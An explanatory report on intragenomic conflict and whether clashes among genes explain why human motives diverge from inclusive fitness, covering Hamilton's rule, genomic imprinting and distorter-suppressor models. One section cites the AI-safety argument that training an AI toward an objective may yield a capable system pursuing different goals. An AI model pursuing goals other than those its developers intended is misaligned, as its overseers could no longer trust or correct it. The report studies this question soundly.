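# Intragenomic conflict and the gap between human motives and genetic fitness

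## The question and the biology it needs

Intragenomic conflict is a clash of evolutionary interests among the genes of a single body. Geneticists have known examples for about a century. The review *Selfish genetic elements* describes Sergey Gershenson's 1928 report of a fruit-fly X chromosome that is passed to more than the expected share of offspring. The resulting broods are mostly daughters, and Gershenson noted that this could drive a population extinct. Human behavior poses a different puzzle. Natural selection makes heritable traits more common over the generations when they lead to more surviving offspring, and it shaped the human brain along with the rest of the body. Yet people use contraception and work for years to gain status among their peers that brings them no extra descendants.

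A couple with the money, health and time to raise six children may decide to have one. Their decision might result from conflict among their genes. Or selection may have left people with motives, such as sexual desire, affection for children and a desire for status, that once led fairly reliably to descendants but now often do not. Determining how much each possibility explains requires some genetics and one piece of arithmetic from the 1960s.

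### Genes, alleles and fair transmission

A gene is a physical stretch of DNA in a particular body. Gardner and Ubeda (2017) insist on this definition in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, and they distinguish the gene from the allele and the locus, which ordinary usage confuses with it. An allele is a variant form, which may exist in millions of bodies at once, and a locus is the place on a chromosome where a gene sits. For example, the allele for blood group O is found across the world, while the copy of it that one woman received from her father is a gene. The distinction matters because only the particular copy has a parent of origin, and much of the biology of conflict depends on which parent that was.

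Most human genes come in pairs because a child receives one set of chromosomes from each parent. An egg or sperm carries only one member of each pair. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each member has a 50 percent chance of being included, so biologists sometimes call meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, "fair".

Fair transmission gives the two members of a pair a common stake in the body they share. If a woman has six children, each copy reaches three of them on average, and if she has one child, each copy has an even chance of reaching it. Neither copy can gain an advantage over the other by changing the size of her family, and both leave more copies when she raises more children. In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, the philosopher David Spurrett (2016) describes this as a picture of genes as equal shareholders in the reproductive success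 of the whole individual. He criticizes the picture but grants that it is "undoubtedly largely correct" for the majority of genes.

### Relatedness and inclusive fitness

In its simplest sense, fitness is the number of offspring that an individual raises to adulthood. An allele whose carriers have above-average fitness becomes more common in the next generation, and if that continues, it may completely replace the other alleles of that gene.

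This leaves sacrifice for anyone other than one's own children unexplained. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that the mathematical models of the time could account for parental care but for almost no other behavior that reduces the number of offspring an animal has. A parent's care spreads the alleles behind it only because each child has a one-half chance of carrying them, and other relatives also have a chance of carrying them. If a man received a gene from his mother, the chance that she also passed that same copy to his full sister is one-half. The same is true of a gene from his father, so the chance for full siblings is one-half, as it is for parent and child. It is one-quarter for half-siblings and one-eighth for first cousins.

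These fractions are values of relatedness, the weight that another's reproduction carries for a gene or an individual. They measure the sharing of gene copies that descend from a recent common ancestor, not overall similarity of DNA. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees share about 95 percent of a person's genes, but selection depends on variation within the breeding population, where a sister has a 50 percent chance of sharing any given variant.

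Hamilton used relatedness to define a broader quantity, inclusive fitness. Begin with the adult offspring that an individual actually produces. Take away whatever part of that number is due to help or harm from others. Then add the effects that the individual has on the reproduction of others, each multiplied by relatedness. The subtraction prevents double counting, since the help that a sister gives goes on her account and not on the account of the sibling who receives it. A costly act of help raises the helper's inclusive fitness when

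−c + br > 0

where c is the cost to the helper in offspring, b is the benefit to the recipient in offspring, and r is the relatedness between them.

Suppose a woman spends so much effort on her sister's household that she raises one child fewer than she would have, and her sister raises three more. Relatedness between sisters is one-half, so the net effect is −1 + (3 × ½) = +½, and selection favors the tendency to help. Counting gene copies gives the same result. The child she did not have would have carried a given gene of hers with probability one-half. Each of the three extra nieces and nephews carries a copy with probability one-quarter, for an expected total of three-quarters of a copy. If her sister had gained only two children, the expected loss and gain would have been equal. Hamilton's own example is that, in a world where genes strictly determined behavior, an animal would give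 its life to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

Hamilton claimed that organisms under such selection should *appear* to be trying to maximize their inclusive fitness. For the algebra to hold, an animal doesn't need to know its coefficients of relatedness or care about descendants, as long as its behavior raises its inclusive fitness often enough. The result is also approximate. Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness always rises when the individuals in his model benefit their neighbors. When they harm their neighbors, he could show only that selection pushes roughly toward higher average inclusive fitness and may overshoot.

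### The fitness gap

An article in *Discover* called the theory that people strive to spread their genes "obviously, crashingly, stunningly wrong", citing contraception, the adoption of unrelated children and vows of celibacy. To measure such cases, this report uses the fitness gap, which is the difference between what people's motives lead them to do and what would maximize their inclusive fitness in the same circumstances.

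The phrase "in the same circumstances" excludes the effects of hardship, so a couple who can feed only one child and have one may show no gap. The gap also depends on more than the number of children. Parents who concentrate their resources on a small family might end up with more grandchildren than parents who spread them across many children, and people without children may help their kin a great deal. But replacing one's own children this way takes a lot of help. In the earlier example, each partner in the couple forgoes five children. To make up for that, each would have to enable his or her own siblings to raise ten children they would not otherwise have raised, or first cousins to raise forty.

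It is also easy to confuse what a person wants with what selection "favors", a word biologists use for whatever leaves more copies of a gene. *Interbirth intervals*, a paper on the spacing of births, warns against this confusion and gives an example in which the two differ. Women often conceive again sooner after a birth than they wish to. If selection shaped the return of fertility after childbirth, this mismatch suggests that the spacing women want is longer than the spacing that maximized their fitness. This would be a small-scale example of a fitness gap, in which the body's timing may track reproduction more closely than the woman's preference does.

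### Why AI safety researchers care

The fitness gap has become a standard example in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that selection applied a single criterion, inclusive fitness, and produced creatures with "a thousand shards of desire". On this account, early brains could not reason about distant descendants, so selection favored rewards for nearer things, such as sweet food and sex, that tended to lead to descendants. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of those rewards. Nate Soares applied the comparison to AI in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Optimizing apes for inclusive fitness did not produce humans who pursue it, even after they could understand the idea; they invented condoms instead. Training an AI system toward an objective might likewise produce a capable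 system that wants something else. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares illustrated the premise by asking whether readers would accept death in exchange for a replacement, built from their own atoms, that did nothing but spread their genes, as a true fitness maximizer would. Soares and Yudkowsky used the comparison again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter that AI Frontiers' summary of the book describes as a cautionary tale.

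An objector can reply that human motives never had a single genetic objective to miss, because the same act can affect the fitness of a person's genes differently. The objector could quote the evolutionary biologist David Haig, who speaks in the interview *Genomic Imprinting* of "different agents within the self" that have "different fitness functions". Hamilton's relatedness fractions illustrate the difference. A man's relatedness to his maternal half-sister is one-quarter, but that figure is an average. A gene he received from their mother has a one-half chance of being in the half-sister too, while a gene from his father has no chance. An act that leaves him with one fewer child and her with three more therefore spreads the maternal gene and reduces the number of copies of the paternal one.

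Gardner and Ubeda define intragenomic conflict as occurring when a change in some trait raises the inclusive fitness of one gene and lowers that of another in the same body. They add that genes do not literally have agendas. Saying that two genes "disagree" about a trait means that one version of the trait would leave more copies of one gene, while a different version would leave more copies of the other. Parental origin is one of several sources of such differences.

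The objection makes two claims: that the couple's genes have no single best family size, and that conflict between those genes explains why the couple has only one child. The first can be true without the second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that having five children would best spread the genes the couple inherited from their mothers, and having six would best spread the genes from their fathers. There is then no single best family size for all their genes, but one child is still far below both. Conflict could explain the couple's choice only if the best family sizes for different genes varied enough to include one, or if the conflict itself did enough damage to account for the gap. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* is an example of a separate criticism, that evolution has no goals of any kind, whether or not genes are in conflict.

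### Two candidate answers

One answer is that conflict between genes is the main cause of the fitness gap. On this view, genes with opposed interests jointly build the brain, and the resulting human motives are a compromise, the result of one side prevailing, or the damage left by an arms race. People fall short of maximizing their inclusive fitness because no process ever pushed all of their genes' effects toward it.

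This is a possible objection to the AI safety argument, not an established school of thought, and the nearest published ideas claim less. Hamilton, Haig and Robert Trivers have all suggested that conflict among genes may underlie the feeling of inner conflict. Spurrett examines this suggestion in detail and rejects the idea that gene conflict predicts inconsistent behavior, though he finds it plausible that opposed genetic interests could exploit the division of labor among brain systems. He also observes that nobody presents gene conflict as the only possible explanation of inner conflict. Inner conflict also does not imply having few descendants, since an indecisive person may still raise many children. The 2015 review *Genomic conflicts and sexual antagonism in human health* comes closer to the objection, because it predicts that gene conflict will move people away from their maximum fitness,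 but the effects it describes are mostly diseases.

There are still reasons to take the conflict answer seriously. Conflict can directly affect reproduction. The model in *Ecology drives intragenomic conflict over menopause* implies that genes from a woman's father gain if her fertility ends earlier, while genes from her mother gain if it continues. This prediction concerns physiology rather than what women want, but it does bear on how many children they have. Some geneticists also give conflict a very large role in genetics generally. *Selfish genetic elements* reports William Rice's conclusion that "nothing in genetics makes sense except in the light of genomic conflicts".

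The other answer is that conflict between genes explains little of the gap. In this view, conflict moves some traits away from the individual optimum, the value that would maximize the inclusive fitness of the organism as a whole, but only slightly. Most of the gap comes from motives that tracked fitness in past environments and track it poorly now. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares hypotheses about falling birth rates, including two versions of this idea. Under "adaptive lag", selection never shaped human psychology to optimize family size because sex led to children anyway, and modern contraception then broke that link. Under "embodied capital", parents are disposed to invest in their children's skills, and a wage economy puts no upper limit on how much they can invest. Both hypotheses class today's low fertility as maladaptive, and neither requires conflict between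 genes.

Gardner and Ubeda lend this answer some support when they write that ordinary genes, which make up most of the genome, have "relatively little scope" for conflict with one another. But this concerns how many genes have opposed interests, not how strongly the few that do can affect a brain. The account of outdated motives also has a weakness, because almost any present-day behavior can be traced after the fact to some drive that might once have increased fitness.

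The answers lead to different expectations. If conflict is the main cause, there should be genes that leave more copies when their bearers have smaller families, or at least genes whose conflict over another trait reduces the number of children as a side effect. Such conflict is far older than the condom, so a wide gap should be old too. If outdated motives are the main cause, the gap should open up where living conditions have changed most, and nearly every gene in the couple with one child should leave fewer copies because of their decision.

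## What genes in one body can disagree about

Whether a gene could gain from its bearer having a smaller family depends partly on how it passes from parent to child. Most human genes sit on the autosomes, the 22 pairs of chromosomes other than the sex chromosomes, and have an even chance of reaching each child. A man's daughters all inherit his X chromosome, while his sons all inherit his Y instead. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food inside each cell, contain a little DNA of their own, which children inherit only from their mother.

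*Cytoplasmic Inheritance and Intragenomic Conflict* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1981) uses these routes to divide the genome into sets of genes that spread best under the same conditions. Selection therefore pushes the genes in a set to affect the body in the same way. The paper lists five sets: the autosomal genes, the genes outside the cell nucleus that come from the mother, the much rarer ones that come from the father, the chromosomal factors that make an animal male, and those that make it female. Two sets are in harmony to the extent that whatever spreads one also spreads the other, and in conflict to the extent that one spreads at the other's expense.

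By this test, mitochondrial and autosomal genes agree about most of a cell's work, since both leave fewer copies when the body is short of energy. They differ over reproduction and the treatment of kin. Sons do not pass on their mother's mitochondrial genes, so those genes reach later generations only through her daughters, while her autosomal genes do so through children of both sexes. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that no sex ratio could suit both sets.

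### When different interests become conflict

Sorting genes by their route misses conflicts between genes that travel the same way. Biologists call the copy of a gene that came from the mother the matrigene, and the copy from the father the patrigene. A man's autosomal matrigenes and patrigenes all have an even chance of reaching each of his children, so Cosmides and Tooby put them in one set. They can still differ over his half-sister, as the previous section showed. Gardner and Ubeda raise this objection, and their own definition starts from the inclusive fitness of each gene. Imagine that gene *a* has full control of some trait. A small change in the trait alters the gene's inclusive fitness by

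ΔHₐ = Σⱼ Δαₐⱼ rₐⱼ

where *j* runs over everyone whom the change affects, including the gene's bearer. Δα is the expected change in that individual's reproduction, and r is the gene's relatedness to that individual. Hamilton's −c + br is the same sum for an act that affects only a helper and one recipient. Now give control to gene *b* in the same body and work out the sum again. The two genes are in conflict if one total is positive and the other negative.

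Two genes in one body do not conflict over a trait when selection pushes both in the same direction, even if it acts more strongly on one. Faria, Varela and Gardner (2017), in *Sexual selection modulates genetic conflicts and patterns of genomic imprinting*, modeled a population in which males harm females while competing for matings, and females can resist at some cost to themselves. When one sex moves away from its birthplace more than the other, a female's matrigenes and patrigenes differ in their relatedness to her neighbors, but they never conflict over how much she should resist. Resistance that raises her own fertility also raises the reproduction of her male relatives nearby, so a difference in relatedness changes the strength of selection on each gene but not its direction. Conflict over a trait like this would require some individuals to gain while others lose.

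The definition also excludes some cases that look like conflict. Under an older, widely used definition from Hurst and colleagues, genes are in conflict whenever the spread of one creates the conditions for another with the opposite effect to spread. Gardner and Ubeda respond with the example of a population whose members are too small on average. A mutation that makes them slightly too large can spread, and then mutations elsewhere that reduce size can spread too, even though the same body size is best for all of these genes throughout.

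An allele can also help one sex and harm the other. Haig, Úbeda and Patten (2014), in *Specialists and Generalists*, give the example of a variant of the human gene HFE that makes the body retain more iron. It benefits women, who lose blood in menstruation and childbirth, and harms men through iron overload. The variant's success depends on the balance of benefit and harm, but the genes within one body need not have opposed interests. Opposite effects on the two sexes in human genetic data are therefore weak evidence of conflict unless the genes' inclusive-fitness interests also differ.

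### Origin, destination and situation

The sum can differ between two genes because their relatedness to someone differs or because the expected effects on reproduction differ. Gardner and Ubeda split the first case by whether the relative is a descendant, which makes three kinds of conflict. They illustrate all three by comparing autosomal genes with genes on the X chromosome.

Origin conflict concerns relatives other than descendants, and it arises because genes came from different ancestors. Suppose a male can help his mother's other children, none of whom share his father. An autosomal gene's relatedness to such a half-sibling is 0.5 if the gene came from his mother and 0 if it came from his father, for an average of 0.25. A gene on his X chromosome must have come from his mother, so its relatedness is 0.5. Autosomal genes gain from the help when the fitness he loses divided by the fitness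 his half-siblings gain is below 0.25, and X-linked genes gain when that ratio is below 0.5.

Suppose he has one fewer child because he helps his half-siblings. If they raise five more between them as a result, both kinds of gene leave more copies. If they raise only one more, both leave fewer. If they raise three more, the X-linked genes leave more copies and the autosomal genes leave fewer. The two kinds of gene conflict only when the half-siblings raise between two and four extra children for each child he forgoes.

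Destination conflict arises because genes differ in their chances of reaching descendants. A father's autosomal gene has a one-half chance of reaching a given daughter, while a gene on his X chromosome is certain to reach her. If he gives up some of his own reproduction to care for his daughters, his autosomal genes gain when the reproduction he loses is less than half of what his daughters gain, and his X-linked genes gain whenever he loses less than they gain.

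In situation conflict, the genes differ in the circumstances in which they tend to occur. Consider a bright ornament that attracts predators to either sex but brings extra matings only to males. Half of all copies of an autosomal gene are in males, compared with a third of the copies of an X-linked gene, because females have two X chromosomes and males have one. If a gene produces the same ornament in both sexes, an autosomal gene for it spreads when the fitness lost to predators is less than half the fitness a male gains from extra matings. An X-linked gene spreads only when the loss is less than a third of that gain. Between those values, selection on autosomal genes favors the ornament and selection on X-linked genes opposes it.

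The same scheme covers selfish genetic elements, stretches of DNA that increase their own transmission to the detriment of other genes in the body.

| Genes | Kind of conflict | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Imprinted genes | Origin | Their activity depends on which parent they came from |
| Meiotic drivers | Destination | They reach more than half of the offspring, and the other copy reaches fewer |
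| Transposable elements | Destination | They copy or move themselves to new places in the genome, so offspring can receive extra copies |
| Mitochondrial genes | Origin and destination | They come only from the mother, and only daughters pass them on |
| Genes on the X and Y | Origin, destination and situation | They differ from autosomal genes in which parent they came from, which children they reach and how often they are in males |
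| Greenbeard genes | Situation | They cause a recognizable marker and favoritism toward others who have it, and genes differ in how often they are in such company |

Some of these transmission advantages are large. Trivers, in *Genetic conflict within the individual*, describes the t haplotype, a form of mouse chromosome 17 that reaches 90 percent of a male's offspring by disabling sperm that carry the ordinary form. Transposable elements and their remains make up at least half of human DNA. Gardner and Ubeda's statement that ordinary autosomal genes form the bulk of the genome is therefore true of the number of genes, not the length of DNA.

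The scheme also explains why those ordinary genes have so little room to conflict. Two autosomal genes in the same woman have the same average relatedness to her sister, her cousin and her children, provided that neither gene drives or has effects that depend on its parent of origin. Unless one responds to some clue about her circumstances that the other lacks, the sum is the same for both, whatever the trait.

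Genes on the X chromosome are the largest exception among normally inherited genes. Gardner and Ubeda single out the X as a likely source of harm to the organism because its genes can be in all three kinds of conflict at once. Trivers estimates that it has well over a thousand genes, compared with about 80 on the Y. He and Austin Burt spent 15 years surveying the literature on genetic conflict for their 2006 book, yet Trivers knew of no good example of an X or Y chromosome biasing a male animal's behavior toward daughters or sons. He suggests that the far more numerous autosomal genes may determine the outcome.

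### The kinship theory of imprinting

Haig's best-known example applies the same arithmetic to matrigenes and patrigenes. As Spurrett recounts it, Bob can help Maddy, his maternal half-sibling, at some cost to himself. His matrigenes gain if her benefit is more than twice his cost, but his patrigenes lose however large the benefit. A gene that has the same effect whichever parent it came from gains only if the benefit is more than four times the cost.

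These thresholds match the earlier ones. An X-linked gene in a male is always a matrigene, so it has the same stake in a maternal half-sibling as other matrigenes do. In the previous section's example, the act leaves a man with one fewer child and his half-sister with three more. This changes the inclusive fitness of a matrigene by −1 + (3 × ½) = +½ and that of a patrigene by −1. For a gene that acts the same from either parent, the change is the average of the two, −1 + (3 × ¼) = −¼. Most of the man's genes therefore lose by the act, even though his matrigenes would gain.

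In Haig's example, the zone of conflict has no upper limit because the patrigenes' relatedness to Maddy is zero. The zone narrows quickly if the siblings may have the same father. If the chance of that is 90 percent, a patrigene's relatedness to the sibling is 0.45. It then gains when the benefit exceeds about 2.2 times the cost, while a matrigene gains when the benefit exceeds twice the cost. Only acts with a benefit between 2 and about 2.2 times the cost produce conflict. Haig (2011) points out in *Genomic Imprinting and the Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* that small differences in relatedness produce only weak selection for genes that act differently depending on which parent they came from. Conflict decreases when parents form lasting bonds and increases when a mother changes partners.

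Without inbreeding, a person's matrigenes and patrigenes are equally related to that person's children and grandchildren, and benefit equally from the person's own survival. Haig therefore predicts no conflict between them over a trade-off that affects only these people. A trait that also affects the person's mother, half-siblings or cousins can still create conflict between them. The menopause model in the previous section gets its result this way, because a person's decision about reproduction may affect relatives on one side of the family more than on the other.

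For any of this to change a trait, a gene's activity has to depend on which parent it came from. Genomic imprinting makes that possible. While eggs and sperm are forming, cells attach chemical marks to certain genes. The marks persist in the child's body and change how active the genes are, sometimes silencing one copy. When the child later makes eggs or sperm, the cells reset the marks to match the child's sex. The same allele can therefore be silent in one generation and active in the next. For example, if a gene is silent only when it comes from the mother, a man can inherit a silent copy from his mother and pass it to his daughter in active form.

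Haig's kinship theory of imprinting explains why selection would favor such an arrangement. An allele that promotes help for the mother's relatives only when it came from the mother can outcompete one that promotes the same help whichever parent it came from. The theory's standard case is a fetus, which draws nutrients from its mother, leaving somewhat less for her later children. Those children may have other fathers, so the fetus's patrigenes benefit from heavier demands on her than its matrigenes do. *Intragenomic politics* (Haig 2006) proposes that the various groups of genes in an offspring form two parties, one that benefits from more demand on the mother and one that benefits from less.

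This conflict is between the genes inherited from each parent, not between the parents themselves. *Mother and Offspring in Conflict*, a reply to researchers who confused the two, points out that a woman's breast tissue contains genes from both her mother and her father. The reply therefore treats the tissue as another place where matrigenes and patrigenes can be at odds, although the father of her child has no genes in it.

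Few genes are imprinted. *The coadaptation theory for genomic imprinting* puts the number known in mammals at about 100, and Spurrett cites estimates for humans of between 100 and 1,000. Not all of them are proven cases of conflict. Under the rival coadaptation theory, imprinting evolves because it helps the traits of mother and offspring fit together, and Spurrett grants that some imprinted genes have no plausible explanation in terms of kinship. In the rest of the genome, the lack of marks showing which parent a gene came from may help prevent conflict. *Genomic imprinting and the units of adaptation* (2014) argues that suppressing this "divisive information" may matter as much to the unity of an organism as suppressing selection within it.

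### From the average to the loudest voice

Different interests alone do not move a trait away from the individual optimum. In the model by Faria and colleagues, an unmarked gene's relatedness to any neighbor is the average of the matrigene's and the patrigene's, which equals the relatedness of the individual as a whole. Gardner and Ubeda conclude that averaging the two sets of interests gives exactly the individual optimum. Haig and colleagues illustrate this with two genes that affect growth before birth, Igf2, which promotes it, and Igf2r, which restrains it. Without imprinting, together they produce a compromise level of growth, even though patrigenes would gain from more growth and matrigenes from less.

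Imprinting can break the compromise through a process biologists call "the loudest voice prevails". Suppose, with invented numbers, that growth depends on the combined output of the two copies of a growth-promoting gene. The best total is 12 units for the patrigene, 8 for the matrigene and 10 for the individual, and each copy starts at 5. Selection favors alleles that produce more when inherited from the father and less when inherited from the mother. The outputs shift to 6 and 4, then to 7 and 3, while the total stays at 10, which is neither copy's optimum. Once the matrigene's output reaches zero, it can fall no further. The patrigene's output then rises to 12, and growth settles at the patrigene's optimum, 2 units above the individual's.

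For a gene that restrains growth, the patrigene instead falls silent, and the matrigene sets growth at its optimum of 8. In both cases, selection does not favor pushing the trait past the active gene's optimum, so the trait departs from either gene's optimum by at most the distance between the two. That distance is small when matrigenes and patrigenes are almost equally related to everyone the trait affects.

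The limit applies to the trait, but not to all the harm the conflict can do. When imprinted genes with opposite effects evolve together, as Igf2 and Igf2r do in a model that Haig and colleagues describe, selection raises the output of the active copy of each. Growth may end up between the two optima while the body uses more and more resources on opposing signals. Gardner and Ubeda warn that this escalation can itself be harmful and can make harmful mutations in these genes more damaging than mutations elsewhere. A person could therefore suffer serious harm from a conflict over a small difference in growth.

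### Interests and outcomes

All the thresholds in this section come from giving one gene at a time full control of a trait. Gardner and Ubeda call this a "battleground" analysis, because it finds where genes have opposed interests. Predicting the "resolution", the trait that actually evolves, requires a model of how the genes share control. In the half-sibling calculation, a male's X-linked and autosomal genes differ over an act that leaves him with one fewer child and gives his half-siblings three more, but we cannot predict from this whether he will help.

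The loudest-voice principle explains how conflict between the two copies of one imprinted gene is resolved. No comparable rule covers the whole genome, and Cosmides and Tooby saw no sure way to predict which genes would prevail. The side with more genes does not always win. In fruit flies, a single mutation called *transformer* turns females into sterile males, overriding the many genes that would have made them fertile females. A small group of genes might therefore have a large effect on a body, unless suppressors, genes elsewhere in the genome that silence them, evolve in time.

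## How far a minority of genes can push a trait

A mitochondrial mutation that kills every male who inherits it but does not harm females will spread if daughters do better without brothers competing for food, because only daughters pass on mitochondrial genes. Rice (2013), in *Nothing in Genetics Makes Sense Except in Light of Genomic Conflict*, calculates the effect on the mother's nuclear genes if her daughters' fitness rises by 50 percent. They gain 0.5 × 0.5 through her daughters and lose 0.5 × 1 through her sons, a net change of −0.25. A nuclear mutation that silenced the killer gene would therefore spread, and the nucleus has thousands of genes in which such a mutation could occur.

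In his 1971 book *Adaptation and Diversity*, the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament in which the majority usually prevails. As Scott and West (2019) explain his argument in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, a selfish genetic element lowers the fitness of most other genes in the body, so selection on those genes favors suppressing it. They also far outnumber the genes that gain, so a suppressor is likely to arise among them. Leigh later called the few genes that gain from distorting a trait a "cabal" and the rest the "commonwealth".

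Leigh showed mathematically that selection could favor a suppressor of a sex-ratio distorter. This left open how far a trait can move before a suppressor spreads, and how long that takes. Scott and West built a series of models to find out.

### When distorters and suppressors spread

The models concern trait distorters, selfish elements that gain by moving some trait of the organism away from the individual optimum. Everyone in the population starts at that optimum. A distorter of strength k moves the trait by k, and an individual with one copy passes it to (1 + t)/2 of offspring instead of half. The transmission bias t lies between 0 and 1 and grows with k. The distortion also reduces the individual's offspring from 1 to 1 − c, where the cost c grows with k too. The distorter spreads from rarity when

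c(k) < t(k)(1 − c(k))

The left side is the number of lost offspring that would have carried the distorter, and the right side is the number of carriers the distorter gains through biased transmission.

Under this condition, even a distorter that every child inherits (t = 1) cannot spread if it reduces its bearers' offspring by half or more. An allele that reduced the couple's family from six children to one would cut each parent's offspring by five-sixths, so it could not have spread this way in any environment where it had that effect.

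An unopposed distorter that meets the condition eventually replaces the alternative allele. Every individual then has two copies, so the distorter no longer has a transmission advantage, but it still lowers everyone's fitness.

A suppressor on another chromosome that acts only when the distorter is present spreads if suppression reduces its bearers' fitness less than the distortion would. As the suppressor becomes common, the distorter loses its transmission advantage. Individuals without the distorter then do best, because neither distortion nor suppression reduces their fitness, and the distorter dies out.

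Scott and West illustrate this with a suppression cost of 0.15, t = 0.87k and c = 0.9k^1.5. The table applies both conditions to distorters of different strengths.

| Strength k | Share of offspring reached from one copy | Cost in offspring | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54% | 3% | Spreads and persists |
| 0.2 | 59% | 8% | Spreads and persists |
| 0.3 | 63% | 14.8% | Spreads and persists, just below the threshold |
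| 0.4 | 67% | 23% | Spreads, then a suppressor eliminates it |
| 0.5 | 72% | 32% | Never spreads |

The threshold is a strength of about 0.30, at which the distortion harms the organism as much as suppressing it would. Weaker distorters remain in the population permanently, while stronger ones cause no lasting distortion. In the long run, a single distorter can therefore harm the organism no more than suppressing it would.

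In this example, suppression reduces the number of offspring by 15 percent, which would be a heavy loss. Scott and West expect the loss from real suppression to be much smaller, because a suppressor can act before a cell has made the distorter's protein. In fruit flies, the gene *nmy* suppresses a sex-ratio distorter called *Dox* by destroying its RNA messages. If suppression reduced offspring by only 1 percent and nothing else in the example changed, the threshold would fall to a strength of about 0.05.

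### Distorters that grow stronger

A distorter might seem safe if it stays below the threshold, but selection also acts on its strength. A mutant version that moves the trait further replaces the original if the extra offspring it reaches outnumber those it loses through the extra cost. Through a series of small mutations, the strength approaches a target at which a further increase would cost exactly as much as it gained:

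t′(k)(1 − c(k)) = c′(k)

Here t′ and c′ are the rates at which the transmission bias and the cost rise with k. If the cost at the target exceeds the cost of suppression, selection pushes distorters past the threshold, and suppressors then eliminate them.

Scott and West simulated this in populations of 2,000. A distorter of strength k had a transmission bias of k and lowered fitness by k/2, while suppression lowered fitness by 0.1. Selection favours suppression once k exceeds 0.2, but the distorters' target strength is 1, the maximum. On average over 100 runs, distorters grew stronger, suppressors grew stronger in response, and the distorters then disappeared.

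The result depends on the numbers, however. In the example from the table, the same equation gives a target of about 0.301, just below the threshold of about 0.303. With only small mutations, that distorter would persist indefinitely and reduce the number of offspring by nearly 15 percent, although one larger mutation could carry it over the threshold. If suppression reduced fitness by only 1 percent, the target would be far above the threshold. The claim that distorters evolve toward their own elimination therefore depends, as much as the original threshold does, on suppression reducing fitness only slightly.

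Strong distorters also tend to disappear faster. In Scott and West's generation-by-generation calculations, distortion that reduced fitness more led to stronger selection for the suppressor, which shortened the time the trait spent away from its optimum. A larger transmission bias lengthened that time, but usually by less.

### A continuing supply of distorters

A suppressor has to arise by mutation, so there may be a delay, ignored so far, between when selection would favor it and when it appears. While it spreads, another distorter may appear elsewhere in the genome. Scott and West therefore ask how far a trait is from its optimum on average over a long time.

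Let θ be the share of the genome that gains from moving a trait in a particular direction. Let ρD be the rate per gene at which new distorters arise among those genes, and ρS the rate per gene at which suppressors arise among the rest. In a genome of γ genes, a new distorter appears every 1/(θγρD) generations, and its suppressor follows 1/((1 − θ)γρS) generations later. If both spread quickly once they arise, the trait is off by k while the population waits for the suppressor, and at its optimum for the rest of the cycle. The long-run average distortion is

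k × θρD / ((1 − θ)ρS)

Genome size cancels out of the formula because a larger genome produces both distorters and suppressors faster by the same factor. The formula applies only to distorters above the suppression threshold, since weaker ones persist.

Scott and West estimate θ for a few real cases. In women, genes on the X chromosomes and genes outside the cell nucleus gain from a surplus of daughters. Together they make up about 4 percent of the total. If distorters and suppressors arise at equal rates, the average distortion is 0.04/0.96 of k, or about 4 percent. In the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, the Y chromosome has about 0.1 percent of the genes, so the average distortion toward sons would be about 0.1 percent of k.

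These averages combine long periods at the optimum with shorter periods of full distortion. In one illustration, Scott and West use a million genes and a rate of 10⁻¹¹ per gene per generation for both distorter and suppressor mutations. They did not estimate these rates from human data. With θ at 0.04, a new distorter appears every 2.5 million generations, and its suppressor arrives about 104,000 generations later, which is 2.6 million years for a species with 25-year generations. At any given moment, a particular trait has about a 4 percent chance of being fully distorted, so the formula is a better guide to many traits in many species than to one trait in one species.

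The equal rates are also an assumption. If suppressors were harder to evolve and arose at a tenth the rate of distorters, the average for θ = 0.04 would rise to about 42 percent of k.

Field evidence suggests that the wait for a suppressor varies a great deal. Scott and West cite a sex-ratio distorter whose suppressor spread through a population in about five generations. *Suppression of Wolbachia-mediated male-killing in the butterfly Hypolimnas bolina involves a single genomic region* describes another butterfly, *Acraea encedon*, in which an inherited element kills males. Surveys in the 1920s found 20 females for every male, and later surveys found the same. Selection for a suppressor should be very strong in this case, yet no suppressor has restored the sex ratio, which shows that a large benefit from suppression does not guarantee that the necessary mutation will occur.

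Scott and West leave some selfish elements out of the model, such as meiotic drivers that disable rival sperm and transposable elements that spread by copying themselves. They do so because these elements do not favor a different value of the organism's trait, and because selection across the whole genome, including on the driver itself, favors reducing the harm they cause. But that harm can still last a long time. *Ancient gene drives* discusses drivers that have stayed at stable frequencies in natural populations, potentially for hundreds of thousands of years, although theory usually predicts that drivers either take over or die out.

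Harm to the host normally limits an element's spread, but *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements* (Schenkel, Patten and Ågren) shows that ecology can weaken or remove this limit through mating systems, population structure and reproductive compensation. Reproductive compensation occurs when parents make up for lost offspring, for instance by producing replacements or giving the survivors more food. An element that kills some offspring then reduces the parents' reproductive success by less than the number of deaths suggests.

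### When the two sides are nearly equal

When θ = 0.5 and the rates are equal, the formula gives an average distortion of k. Each suppressor arrives just as the next distorter appears, so the trait never returns to its optimum for long. Scott and West treat 0.5 as the maximum value of θ because they define the individual's interest as that of the majority of its genes.

Near this maximum, several distorters are often present at once, and the amount of distortion depends on how they interact. In simulations, larger genomes had more distortion when each distorter needed its own suppressor, but less when suppressors also partly silenced distorters they had not evolved against. With θ at 0.1, distortion was small in both cases and genome size hardly affected it.

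Imprinted genes are the most likely place to find such an even contest, but there are two ways to count them. Scott and West model a gene that is active only when inherited from the mother and that increases help to relatives. In a plain-language account of *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, they describe this as a conflict between imprinted and non-imprinted genes. On that count, the cabal is small. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and estimates of the number of imprinted genes range from 100 to 1,000, so θ would be between 0.5 and 5 percent even if every imprinted gene gained from the same distortion. The non-imprinted majority gains from restoring the individual optimum.

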